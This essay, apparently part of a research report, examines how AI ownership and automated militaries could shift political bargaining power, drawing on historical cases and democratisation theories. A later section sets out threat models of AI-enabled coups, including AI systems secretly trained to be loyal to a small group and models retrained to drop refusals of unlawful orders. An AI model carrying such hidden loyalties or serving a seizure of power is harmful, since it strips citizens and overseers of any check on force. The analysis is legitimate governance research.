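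**Private firms the state can tax at will.** Suppose the companies have lost their exit option, for instance through a tax agreement between governments. The government can collect 80 without the owners' goodwill and perhaps 82 with it, so the owners can get very little in return for cooperating. They keep their legal title, but the government has little need to bargain with them because it can take the income regardless of who owns the shares. Whoever controls the treasury gains, which could be a dictator or an elected parliament. Ross's account of how states capture mineral rents likewise includes taxes on private companies alongside state-owned enterprises.

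**State-owned AI.** The government receives the full profit of 100 and has no private owners to bargain with, but other people may still be able to cut off the money. If a foreign chipmaker could reduce the profit from 100 to 60 by refusing to deliver, the government would concede up to 40 to keep the chips coming. Engineers who alone know how to run the system have similar leverage, at least until someone else learns. Political voice goes to whoever is hardest to replace, and those people may be in another country. Oil states depended on outsiders in this way when foreign companies controlled the technology, which is why Jones Luong and Weinthal distinguish state ownership with control from state ownership without it.

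Ordinary citizens have no economic leverage under state ownership, but their living conditions can vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell much more slowly, from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Both countries' autocrats had been in power since the 1970s. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler thought he faced, which had more to do with force than with money.

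If the whole population owns the shares, its political voice depends largely on what people actually receive. If a public fund holds the shares for them, the government controls the income and citizens are in the same position as under state ownership, except that the money is legally theirs. That legal claim may matter a great deal in Norway but very little in Equatorial Guinea.

If each person holds shares in their own name, the 100 goes to citizens first and the government has to tax them to get any of it. This resembles the old fiscal contract, except that a shareholder has almost no way to withhold the tax if the company deducts it before paying the dividend, so the government gains very little by pleasing her. The shares would give citizens leverage over the government only if they also carried control of the companies, and millions of small shareholders would have to act together to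 use that control.

People would also have to keep their shares. Beblawi describes how, during a stock market boom, Kuwait's government allotted every citizen shares in new public companies. People who didn't want theirs sold the right to buy them, and an active trade developed. If people with no wages sold AI shares to pay the rent, ownership would soon return to a few rich investors, whose influence would depend on whether they could take their money elsewhere. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would leave people with an asset they could neither sell nor move, which the government might find easy to cancel.

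Any of these arrangements could turn into another. Beblawi thought that if a few people controlled a large external rent, they would either use their economic power to seize political power or provoke the political elite into taking the rent from them. He mentions this only in passing, but his definition depends on it, because he uses it to explain why the government ends up with the money. For AI, it implies that either a government or a handful of immensely rich companies could take over the other, ending the bargaining that fiscal-contract theory tends to assume will continue indefinitely.

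### Stakes that governments already hold

Governments have begun to buy shares in the companies that make AI possible, though so far this looks little like state ownership of AI. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants it had already awarded the company. Intel said the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most matters. Intel had suspended its dividend the year before, so the shares gave the government no regular income at the time.

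Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6% of TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and has a representative on the company's board. This gives Taiwan's government a voice inside the company, but its power to license exports and supply electricity, which it would have without owning any shares, probably matters more.

Foreign governments can hold shares too. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, joined OpenAI's funding round that October and has also invested in xAI. Norway's oil fund owns small stakes in most of the large listed technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Any profit from these holdings would be income from abroad that goes straight to the state and takes almost no local labour to earn, which is close to Beblawi's definition of rent. It would free Abu Dhabi's rulers from depending on their own taxpayers without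 giving them much power over the companies, because the companies' data centres and head offices are mostly in the United States. These governments' interests could also conflict with those of the US government, because they would gain as shareholders if an American AI company moved its profits out of reach of the US tax authorities.

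## Force: who gains when armies need fewer people

The Russian state could take Yukos from its owners because police officers, tax inspectors and judges obeyed the government. Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them, and those people could refuse or ask for something in return. If machines did their work, whoever commanded the machines could take more from everyone else, and soldiers and police would have little to bargain with.

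### What war made rulers concede

Charles Tilly gave the fullest version of bellicist theory in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). A ruler at war needs soldiers, food, horses and weapons, and the money to pay for them. His subjects want to keep their sons and their grain, so they hide them, riot or rebel. The ruler can send troops, but troops cost money too, and a ruined province pays little tax the next year. He therefore tends to mix punishment with compromise. He hangs a few ringleaders, confirms the town's old privileges and agrees to consult an assembly before he asks for more. The tax offices and the rights often remain after the war ends. Tilly thought that much of modern citizenship had built up from bargains like these without anyone planning it.

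War did not have this effect everywhere, and Tilly explained the differences partly by the resources each ruler could extract. In Venice and the Dutch Republic, merchants had enough money to hire armies, and they largely ran the government. Russia had few rich merchants, so the tsars gave landlords control over the peasants in return for their service, and drafted peasants into one of the largest armies in Europe. The peasants remained serfs. They contributed a great deal (R), but with the landlords' help the tsar could take nearly all of it by force (S), so he had little reason to offer them anything.

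### From knights to conscripts

New weapons have repeatedly changed whose cooperation a ruler needed. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, trace this idea to Aristotle, who linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy, and galleys, which poor men rowed, to radical democracy. They also cite Max Weber's view that medieval knights made feudal organisation inevitable. Few kings could pay and equip knights from a central treasury, so kings granted them land, and men with land, horses and castles expected the king to consult them.

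Cannon weakened the nobles by making their castles easier to destroy, but gunpowder armies were large and expensive. Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, summarise the usual account of what followed. A soldier could learn to use a musket quickly, but muskets worked best when many men fired together, so rulers needed big armies and officials to recruit and supply them. To get the money and men, rulers gave legal rights to people who lent to the state, and representation in return for taxes and conscription. Lenders were in an especially strong bargaining position because they could refuse the next loan without taking up arms.

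In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth trace the relationship between war and democracy from ancient Athens to the twentieth century. They argue that ordinary men gained political rights when rulers needed them to win wars, and that even long periods of war brought them nothing when rulers could fight without them. Rulers also needed money for war, so the bargains that lasted tended to protect the property of the rich. The book compares long stretches of history in which much besides warfare changed, so it makes the bargain plausible but does not isolate its effect.

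Rulers could also offer soldiers something other than a vote. *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2017) describes how states began replacing mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century. To make people willing to fight, elites provided public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a common national identity. A conscript's village might therefore get a school that taught his children to love their country, while he still had no say in its government.

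### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines why great powers began to field mass armies and later stopped. Its data cover 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. The average army grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to almost 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population in the army stayed below 2% on average for three centuries and then doubled to 3.4%.

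Researchers compared each country's armies before and after three dates. They found no general increase after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were on average about 2 million larger, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles had become practical, that share fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level.

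Their explanation is largely about how armies were fed. Armies used to live off the surrounding land or from wagons, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could keep an army that size supplied. Later, missiles and guided weapons let states destroy distant targets without moving an army there.

The evidence is stronger for railways than for missiles. Countries with more track had larger wartime armies, and earlier research by Dan Bogart suggests that governments expecting war seldom laid extra track for that reason. Onorato and his co-authors have no similar evidence for missiles, which governments may have bought because they already wanted smaller armies. Great powers also fought few wars after 1970.

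The study explains the size of armies, but the link between army size and political rights is looser. It counts conscription as universal only if property owners had no exemption and could not pay for a substitute. Britain introduced universal conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, much as the theory predicts. But France gave all men the vote in 1848, after a revolution, and some social groups could avoid military service until 1905.

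A ruler with money could also hire foreign soldiers instead of relying on his own people. Sweden's army in 1632 equalled 19% of its population, the highest rate in the data, but many of the soldiers were foreigners. In several important battles near the end of the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command. A king who can hire foreigners has less need to bargain with his own farmers. An automated army would reduce that need in the same way, and he wouldn't have to hire foreigners either.

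### Weapons that help rulers against their subjects

An army that needs fewer soldiers may still have to confront large crowds. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) records when each independent country obtained 29 types of weapon, from muskets to combat helicopters, between 1820 and 2010. The weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. Many autocrats therefore had machine guns and tanks while their countries were still poor, whereas in Western Europe the weapons arrived as the middle class was growing.

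Researchers comparing countries with the same income per head found that autocracies with better weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democratic. Popular resistance made democratisation more likely, but only where the country's weapons were no more advanced than its economy.

A dictator who expects trouble may buy more weapons, so dictatorship and weapons could go together even if the weapons had no effect on democracy. To deal with this, Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to those nearby. This method works only if other countries' weapons affect a country's politics solely through the weapons it then acquires. In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) tested the result by giving older weapons less weight and by leaving out one country, decade or region at a time.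 The result largely held. But when they randomly shuffled the predicted arsenals 1,000 times, they found that the real predictions were more closely related to income, trade and war than chance would easily explain. Any of these could affect democracy other than through a country's own weapons. They present this doubt cautiously because limited computing power kept them from running a fuller version of the test.

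Even a government that acquired these weapons for other reasons could then use them for repression at home. In their later data, Hariri and Wingender found that a country at war in the decade after a weapon's invention adopted it about two and a half years sooner, other things being equal. Governments also adopted a weapon sooner when a neighbour had bought it.

Better weapons also save labour, and states with more advanced arms have fewer soldiers for the same military spending. Wingender told the magazine Scientia that modern autocrats need "fewer loyal men". But they still depend on people. A tank crew can change sides, and even the armed drones in the newer data mostly have human pilots. The historical evidence covers rulers who depended on fewer people than before, so applying it to rulers who depend on almost nobody is an extrapolation.

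### Owning, operating, supplying and switching off

A medieval knight owned his horse and armour, fought with them, paid for replacements and could go home after his customary forty days of service. Later armies split these roles between different people. A conscript owned and supplied nothing, but he operated the rifle, and enough conscripts could stop the army by refusing to fight. With an autonomous drone, the state might own the aircraft, a company might supply the software that operates it, and someone else might hold the codes that can ground the whole fleet.

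The leverage each role gives depends on how much the ruler would lose before he found a substitute. Suppose a force is worth 10 a month to the ruler, and he needs six months to replace its supplier. If the supplier withholds spare parts and the force loses a tenth of its original strength each month, the ruler loses 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and so on, or 21 in total. If the supplier can shut the force down overnight, the ruler loses 60. If a second supplier could take over after one month, these losses would fall to 1 and 10. In each case, the ruler should concede no more than this loss to avoid a stoppage, and less if he can compel the supplier to carry on.

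A supplier's refusal can take effect slowly, as it did in Iran. The Shah bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States, which stopped delivering parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some of the planes flying for decades by stripping others for parts and finding more elsewhere.

Operators can act faster, but they need to act together. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and the army entered the city anyway. In Petrograd in February 1917, so many soldiers joined the crowds that the tsar had no reliable troops to send against them, and he abdicated within days.

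### A company with an army, and companies that only sold to one

The East India Company owned weapons and employed the men who used them, and it governed territory in India with this army. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom it had defeated the year before, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By 1803 it had an army of nearly 200,000, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019), about twice the size of Britain's.

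In London, months away by sea from its army, the Company's influence came from its money and its friends in Parliament. In 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have put its affairs under commissioners named by Parliament, and the king dismissed the ministry that had proposed the bill. But a year later Parliament put a board of ministers in charge of the Company's political business, and in 1813 and 1833 it took away the Company's trading monopolies. The Company could not resist, because it depended on Parliament to renew its charter and on the Royal Navy to protect its ships.

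In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the following year the Crown took over the Company's territory and troops. The Company's European soldiers protested that they had been transferred without being asked, and the government eventually let those who objected go home. Parliament could transfer an army by law, but the government still had to come to terms with the soldiers.

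Military contractors in early modern Europe had more direct access to rulers, and some became dukes. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, but he changed sides, besieged Milan and became its duke in 1450. Albrecht von Wallenstein raised an army on credit for Emperor Ferdinand II in 1625 and received the duchy of Mecklenburg in return. Ferdinand dismissed him in 1630, but the Swedes were winning and he soon had to take Wallenstein back on terms much more favorable to the general. When Wallenstein began negotiating with the enemy on his own account, the emperor secretly released his officers from their duty to obey him, and some of them killed him in 1634.

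Sforza's troops followed him, and Milan had no adequate force to replace them. Ferdinand could bypass Wallenstein by appealing to his officers. Both men had supplied armies, but their fates depended on whom the soldiers would obey. Contractors who could not turn their troops against their employer generally had to settle for money, land or a title, if he paid them at all.

Modern arms makers have usually sold weapons without controlling the people who use them. In 1915, Britain's Munitions of War Act limited profits in controlled factories to a fifth above their pre-war level, even though the country was desperately short of shells and its manufacturers should have been in a strong position. The Act also restricted strikes, but ministers had first negotiated with the trade unions, which wanted limits on profits and a promise to restore their old working practices after the war. The government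 could replace an uncooperative owner by putting officials in charge of his factory, but it could not replace the skilled workers.

Arms makers can still win political favours. In 1971 the US Congress rescued Lockheed, a major military supplier, by guaranteeing up to $250 million of its loans. The Senate approved the guarantee by a single vote. Such companies have a political voice on budgets, exports and contracts, but they have not gained the general right to be consulted that barons once won. They also could not have turned the army against the government or immediately stopped the army from fighting.

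Software may allow a supplier to block a military operation by withholding service. In 2022 Elon Musk, who held no public office, declined to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Russian-occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian attack by naval drones. Ukraine owned and operated the drones, but it could not carry out the attack as planned without the connection. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made part of the arrangement more formal. A company that hosts military AI on its own servers would have similar power over a much larger part of an army.

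### Who would command an automated force

Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can not only refuse orders but also overthrow a government that treats them or their families too badly, or stand aside while someone else does. Citizens can revolt as a last resort, but AI could predict and shut down unrest before it put real pressure on the government. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials have good reason to prefer AI systems, which do not form independent power bases "if successfully controlled".

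That condition matters here because the argument shows that soldiers and citizens lose leverage, but not who gains it. A ruler who no longer needs an army of 100,000 might still need a few hundred engineers to maintain the software that replaces it, and each engineer could do far more damage by refusing to work than a soldier could. But a ruler can afford to make a few hundred people rich. Conscripts came from ordinary families all over the country, which is partly why they hesitated to shoot at crowds. A small, well-paid technical staff would be a poor substitute for them as a check on the government.

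Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine who would command an automated military in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). *Extreme power concentration* describes three routes to an automated military coup. Developers could openly train military systems to obey a head of state or another official instead of the law. Someone could train the systems to be secretly loyal to a person or small group, such as the leaders of an AI company. Or a company or country with much better hacking tools could disable other people's systems or take them over. Coups have always needed some soldiers to cooperate and others not to act, and a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Someone who controlled enough of the machines would not need to persuade any soldiers to help or stand aside.

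A secret loyalty is of little use for bargaining. A company can extract concessions by threatening to switch off an army only if the government knows the company can do it, and a government that discovers this hidden control will try to remove it. Whoever holds the army's secret loyalty therefore has good reason to stay quiet until he is ready to use it. Like Sforza, he has a force that would follow him against his employer, and he might seize power instead of bargaining for a say in government.

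Training the systems to refuse unlawful orders could restore part of the check that soldiers used to provide. Copies of one model would not need to organise a mutiny, since each properly trained copy would refuse on its own. But anyone able to retrain the model could remove the refusal from every copy at once, and would have to win over far fewer people than a general who wanted human soldiers to fire on a crowd.

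### When the head of state has the advantage

Bargaining theory predicts that the head of state, rather than the AI firm, gains power when the government can keep its forces working without the firm's consent. The firm then has little more leverage than an ordinary arms manufacturer. To keep its forces working, the government needs its own copy of the model, the chips and electricity to run it, engineers who can repair and update it, and confidence that the firm has not kept access to it. A rival supplier could provide some of these. It also helps if the firm's managers and data centres are inside the country, where the police can reach them.

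The firm has more bargaining power if it runs the model on its own servers, has no serious rival and must update the system constantly to keep it ahead of an enemy's. The owner of a data centre loses leverage once it has paid for the building, but the firm may gain leverage after the sale, because an army that has discharged its soldiers and closed its training schools cannot easily go back to fighting without the software. A cautious government would therefore agree terms for access and control before it became dependent, and defence ministries and AI companies already argue over these terms.

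War strengthens both the government and its AI supplier. A government under attack cannot wait six months for a new supplier, so it might concede almost anything, as Ferdinand did when he recalled Wallenstein. It may also have emergency powers that it lacks in peacetime, though courts can limit them. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The steel companies kept their mills because Truman obeyed the ruling. An AI firm relying on the same protection would need the officials or machines that enforced the law to obey the courts too.

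Most countries would probably have to buy military AI from abroad. Their head of state might then depend less on the country's own soldiers, but could lose leverage to a foreign one. The buyer's police couldn't reach the supplier, but the supplier's home government could order it to stop updates, much as Washington cut off parts for Iran's fighter jets.

A legislature could instead control whether an automated army can operate. From 1689 the English Parliament usually renewed the Mutiny Act for only about a year at a time, and without it officers had no legal power to court-martial soldiers for desertion or mutiny in peacetime. This gave the king a strong reason to keep summoning Parliament. Software runs without the threat of court martial, so a law of this kind would not restrain an automated army by itself. An authorisation code that expired each year might, provided the head of state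 could not issue the next one himself.

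## What bargaining leaves out: compulsion, revolt and votes already granted

A legislature that renewed an army's authorisation code every year would protect citizens only if it still answered to them. Bargaining theories explain legislatures by what rulers once needed from their subjects, which suggests that legislatures will lose their power once rulers no longer need those things. But many early members of the English Parliament attended because the king ordered them to, and nineteenth-century workers may have won the vote by frightening the rich, not by paying them. Today, millions of people vote who have no job and pay little tax, and few politicians would dare to suggest they shouldn't.

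### Ordered to attend

When Edward I summoned representatives of the counties and towns in 1295, he told each community to give its representatives full power to commit it to whatever Parliament decided. Boucoyannis traces this power to Roman law, in which an agent could commit the person he represented to accept a court's judgment. This helped the king because a town whose representative had agreed to a tax could no longer refuse to pay by saying it had never consented. In her account, representation in England began as a duty to the Crown and only later became a right.

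She uses "compellence" to mean a ruler's capacity to force the powerful to pay taxes and attend assemblies. English barons held their land from the king and had to come when he called. A baron who stayed away without written permission faced a penalty. Communities paid their own representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be twice the daily wage for military service. At first, few men served more than once. Re-election became more common from the 1310s, as Parliament gained power in its dealings with the king, and by the early fifteenth century seats were so desirable that new laws were meant to keep outsiders from taking them.

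Boucoyannis disputes even Magna Carta, which looks like a better case for bargaining theory because King John had lost a war in France and needed money when he conceded rights to his barons in 1215. She argues that the barons rebelled because John had been taking extortionate sums from them for most of his reign, which a weak king could not have done. Only two of the Charter's 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later versions left both out. By 1400 Parliament had asked kings to reconfirm the Charter forty times, offering taxes in exchange. She takes this as a sign that taxpayers got little for their money, since they kept buying promises that kings had already broken. Edward likewise abolished a hated tax on wool under pressure in 1297 and brought it back in 1303.

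### Where subjects drove a harder bargain

If weak rulers concede more, France should have ended up with the stronger parliament. French assemblies claimed the right to judge whether a war was necessary, refused money for wars that were only threatened, and sometimes got a refund if no war came. In 1355, with an attack imminent, the Estates agreed to pay for the country's defence if they could meet regularly, control how officials collected and spent the taxes, and take part in government. They also wanted nobles to pay more than rich commoners, but the nobles did not comply and the agreement collapsed. French kings did not call the national Estates-General between 1614 and 1789, although some provincial assemblies survived.

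Towns in Spain sent representatives to assemblies long before English towns did, from the late 1180s in León and from 1214 in Catalonia and Aragon. Boucoyannis thinks the towns were included early because rulers on the Continent were too weak to tax the nobility and had to turn to the towns instead. But towns could not resist a king for long without the nobles, who had little reason to attend an assembly that decided taxes they didn't pay. The assemblies of Castile, Aragon and Catalonia kept meeting into the eighteenth century but could not control their kings.

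English barons did pay taxes, so they had a reason to organise in Parliament, the one place where they might limit what the king took. Parliament lasted, and it also raised more money. According to the historian Joseph Strayer, England in the 1290s could match France "man for man" and "pound for pound" with less than a fifth of France's population.

Poland is hard to fit into this account. Its nobles won a drastic cut in the taxes on their estates in 1374, yet from 1505 the king needed the consent of a parliament they dominated to make new laws. That parliament lasted until the 1790s, when neighbouring powers finished dividing up the country. They succeeded partly because parliament had never paid for an adequate army. Boucoyannis also starts from a strong English Crown, attributing its strength to the king's position as landlord of the whole country, so she explains what a strong state made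 possible better than how a state becomes strong. In *Taxation of the Rich and the Origins of Constitutionalism*, Boucoyannis (2014) proposed to test her theory on nineteenth-century Europe and on resource-rich states, but its reach beyond the Middle Ages was still a hypothesis at that point.

A defender of bargaining theory can accept most of Boucoyannis's evidence. The king could compel barons to attend, but he would hardly have asked for their consent so often if he could have collected the same money without it. What they gained by attending depended on what they could refuse. Levi describes a sequence in which a weak king had to accept a parliament, which then made taxes easier to collect, and calls this a paradox. Boucoyannis rejects that order of events because the English Crown was strong before Parliament existed. But she separates the origin of institutions from their later history,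 and accepts that bargaining may be important later, when institutions survive, admit new groups or give them wider rights.

Most rich countries that are adopting AI have had parliaments for generations, so they are at the stage where she allows for bargaining. Her historical account therefore gives no reason to think that AI owners will fail to get what they want from governments, but it does cast doubt on whether they would use their leverage to obtain, or even preserve, anything like a parliament.

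### Owners nobody can tax

An AI company that pays the same tax as every other company has reason to care who writes tax law. It may follow budget debates, support parties and defend the legislature's right to approve new taxes. But if it can get a private exemption from a minister by threatening to leave, it will lobby the minister instead. Once all the large AI companies have done this, the legislature is left debating taxes on people who cannot refuse to pay, much like the Spanish assemblies whose nobles stayed away. The owners then have privileges, and the one institution where other people might have been heard has lost its most powerful defenders.

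In this case, political voice would pass to AI owners, as predicted, but only as informal influence. This outcome would be worse for everyone else than the medieval English bargain, in which barons protecting their own money built an institution that townsmen could later use.

Fiscal-contract theory and compellence theory predict opposite effects if governments close tax loopholes. Under fiscal-contract theory, better enforcement removes the owners' exit option, so they no longer have reason to expect a say. If Boucoyannis is right about compellence, taxes that owners can't escape give them a reason to organise and strengthen the legislature. Both could happen at once, since a company might have less power to negotiate its own deal but more interest in joining others to influence the law.

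The comparison with medieval nobles has limits. A modern legislature has paid members and regular elections, and it can meet whether or not the head of an AI company attends. A company that pays no tax may still care a lot about laws on safety or copyright. And owners who took more interest in the legislature might try to buy it instead of strengthening it. Untaxed owners endanger representative government, but they wouldn't necessarily cause it to decline as the French Estates did.

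### Why promises of money may not stop a revolution

People can also make a government listen by threatening to overthrow it. An unemployed person can riot as well as an employed one, so this source of influence doesn't disappear when machines take people's jobs. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote mainly to prevent revolution. The puzzle is why they didn't simply hand out money, since voters would go on taxing them long after the danger had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson's answer is a commitment problem:

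1. Poor people can threaten a revolution only now and then, for example during a slump or after a lost war.
2. While the threat lasts, the rich are willing to pay to avert it.
3. Once the threat has passed, they have no reason to go on paying, and poor people know this.
4. If a few payments are worth less than a revolution, poor people will revolt despite the offer.
5. The vote lets them set taxes in later years too, so the rich can prevent a revolution by granting it.

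As University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* explains, the problem arises only if the rich can't pay enough in one go.

A few invented figures show how the model's argument works. A poor person earns 50 a year, which would rise to 70 if the government taxed the rich as heavily as it could. A revolution would give her only 60 a year from then on, because it would destroy part of the country's wealth. She values money next year at nine-tenths of the same amount now.

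If a serious threat arises in one year out of twenty, a ruling elite that pays only when threatened gives a citizen without the vote the equivalent of about 53 a year, and she would rather revolt. If she gets the vote, she receives 70 every year and has no reason to revolt. If a serious threat arises every other year, the elite's payments are worth 61 a year to her, and it can keep power without giving anyone the vote.

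In this model, people who can often threaten to revolt are therefore less likely to win the vote, because they can trust the elite to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare state without handing over power, while Britain and France extended the franchise. They later corrected the formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. When threats of revolt are moderately frequent, the elite in the example may do better to pay now and put off extending the vote until a later crisis.

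The historical evidence supports the theory better in some cases than in others. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, though many large demonstrations elsewhere achieved nothing obvious. In Britain, riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before a reform that enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The case for the 1832 reform is weaker than it looked, because Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpreted the words of the prime minister, Earl Grey, which they had used to show that he feared a rebellion. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly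 to changing attitudes, because the suffragettes never seriously threatened a revolution, so fear of revolt can't explain why women, who make up about half of today's electorate, gained the vote.

### If revolt becomes hopeless

Automated police and soldiers could make a revolution much less promising. Suppose a threat still arises in one year out of twenty, but a revolution would bring the poor person 52 a year instead of 60. The elite's occasional payments, worth 53, are then enough to keep her quiet, and she no longer gets the vote. If a revolution would bring her only 45, she is better off with her ordinary income of 50, and the elite pays her nothing. People without a vote would lose their best chance of winning one well before a revolution became impossible.

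Elites may not stop at handouts. In *Democratization or Repression*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a small concession can look like weakness and encourage more radical demands, so rulers may have to choose between repression and full democracy. Rulers would find that choice easier if repression took less effort.

None of this shows that people who already have the vote would lose it. The 2000 model assumes that a vote, once granted, is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that it is hard to exclude people once they can vote and have formed parties, but it failed in Argentina. Men there could vote effectively from 1912, but coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and the country recovered it each time. Britain had no such reversals. To explain the difference, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) allows the rich to take power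 back by a coup. A coup is tempting if inequality is high, because poor voters then choose high taxes, and if it would disrupt the economy only a little.

Fear of revolt can protect an existing democracy in their model, because if the rich seize power, they may have to give it back in the next crisis. Suppose democracy costs a rich family 15 a year in extra tax, a coup would cost it 100 in lost income, and the family discounts the future at the same rate as the poor person did. If unrest would restore democracy after five years, a coup would save the family tax worth only about 61 today, which is less than the coup would cost. If nobody could ever force the elite out again, the saving would be worth 150, so the loss of any hope of revolt can make a coup worth attempting, even though it doesn't itself take anyone's vote away.

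Automation might also reduce the 100, since strikes would do less damage and plotters would need fewer people. The voters' best defence in the model is to cut taxes on the rich when a coup looks likely. This can save the democracy, though voters then get less of what they want. They would like to promise permanently low taxes, but they cannot bind future voters. In its background paper for the economics prize that the two men shared with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes such commitment problems as a reason inefficient institutions survive.

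Acemoglu and Robinson also expect democracy to be less secure where taxes do little economic damage, as in countries that depend on natural resources. Voters there would choose higher taxes, which gives the rich more to gain from a coup. A large AI sector whose profits were easy to tax could have the same effect.

The rich elite never loses power to a third party in either model. It shares power when people threaten revolution, and keeps or retakes power when they can no longer revolt. If AI owners are that elite, the revolt theory points to concentrated power and doesn't support the claim that owners will lose their influence along with everyone else.

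### People who vote without being needed

Retired people do little paid work, and many receive more from the government than they pay in, but politicians still find them hard to ignore. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for Americans who retired early, and within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the cuts. Retired Americans couldn't go on strike or move a factory abroad, but they voted in large numbers.

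Elections give people a new bargaining resource, a vote that politicians need and cannot easily take by force. This may explain why people who won the vote as workers or soldiers can keep their influence after they stop working or fighting. But votes matter only if politicians who lose an election leave office. If a president refused to go, officials could ignore his orders, soldiers could stay in barracks and workers could stop the economy. Pensioners benefit from other people's ability to do these things. Their example is also useful evidence only about a minority, in a country where most voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone lived as pensioners do, there would be far fewer officials, soldiers and workers to rely on.

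Poor people on public support haven't always had this protection. Until 1918, a British man who took poor relief lost his right to vote. Parliament abolished the rule in the same wartime Act that gave the vote to nearly all men.

Kuwait's government comes closer to being able to do without most citizens' money and work. Its citizens pay no personal income tax, and foreigners do most of the private-sector jobs. Kuwaitis have nevertheless elected a national assembly for much of the time since 1963, and its members could question ministers and force them out. The emir suspended it in 1976 and again in 1986. In October 1990, in exile after Iraq's invasion, the ruling family promised leading Kuwaitis that it would restore the constitution, and elections followed in 1992. In May 2024 a later emir suspended the assembly for up to four years. Untaxed citizens had kept a real political voice for decades,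 but it was insecure, and they regained it after the 1986 suspension when the ruler badly needed their support.

Using data from the same years as his study of oil, Ross found in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) that countries where taxes were high relative to government spending tended to become more democratic. The reason may be that people object to paying a lot and getting little for it. He found no support for the prediction that countries become more democratic when taxes take a larger share of national income, as they should if people demand a say simply because they dislike paying tax.

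A government that spent AI revenue generously and taxed its citizens lightly would therefore face less pressure to democratise. Ross's measure is less useful for a government that neither taxes its citizens nor gives them much, because they would pay a low price for services and still have good reason to be angry. His result also concerns what makes countries more democratic, so a low price might keep a dictator in power without giving an elected government a way to abolish elections.

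### People who lost the vote

In most of the famous cases of disenfranchisement, governments do not seem to have taken the vote from people because they no longer needed them. In 1850, two years after all Frenchmen had gained the vote, the National Assembly took it from 2.8 million of them, largely by requiring three years' residence in one place. This hit workers who moved to find jobs. The French economy needed their work as much as before, but the conservatives who passed the law feared how they would vote.

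Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900, after a new state constitution had introduced literacy and property tests. The cotton and sugar plantations still depended on Black labour, but this did not protect Black voters, because landowners could force them to work through debt, violence and laws that left them few alternatives, and the federal government had stopped defending their rights. In the bargaining model, R was high but S was close to R, as it had been for Russia's serfs.

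The Jews of medieval England, who never had a vote, are a closer match. Kings protected Jewish moneylenders partly because they could tax them heavily. In the 1240s the Jewish community held wealth equal to about a third of the coinage in circulation, but by 1258 the Crown had taken more than half of its capital. Boucoyannis writes that by 1290 the community was too poor to be of financial interest to the king. Parliament asked Edward I to expel the Jews, and he did so within months and received a tax of £110,000, the largest of his reign. Religious hatred was also a cause, and other European rulers expelled Jews without a parliament asking them to. But Edward lost almost nothing by agreeing, because the Crown had already taken most of the community's wealth.

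These cases suggest that people lose rights when someone wants to take those rights away and would lose little by doing so. Economic uselessness can reduce that loss, as it did in 1290, but it doesn't provide the motive. AI might create a motive if voters without wages demanded large transfers from a few owners. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the rich to consider a coup in that situation.

### From unneeded to unheard

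The best-supported step is from "the government does not need these people" to "it will not give them new rights". The revolt model implies it if force also becomes easy to use, and Ross's finding on the price of government supports it too. It applies most directly to people living under dictatorships today, who could become less likely to win a political voice as AI revenue and automated policing spread. Citizens of established democracies are in a stronger position because someone would have to take away the votes they already have, and how hard that would be depends on courts, parties, officials and whoever controls the armed forces.

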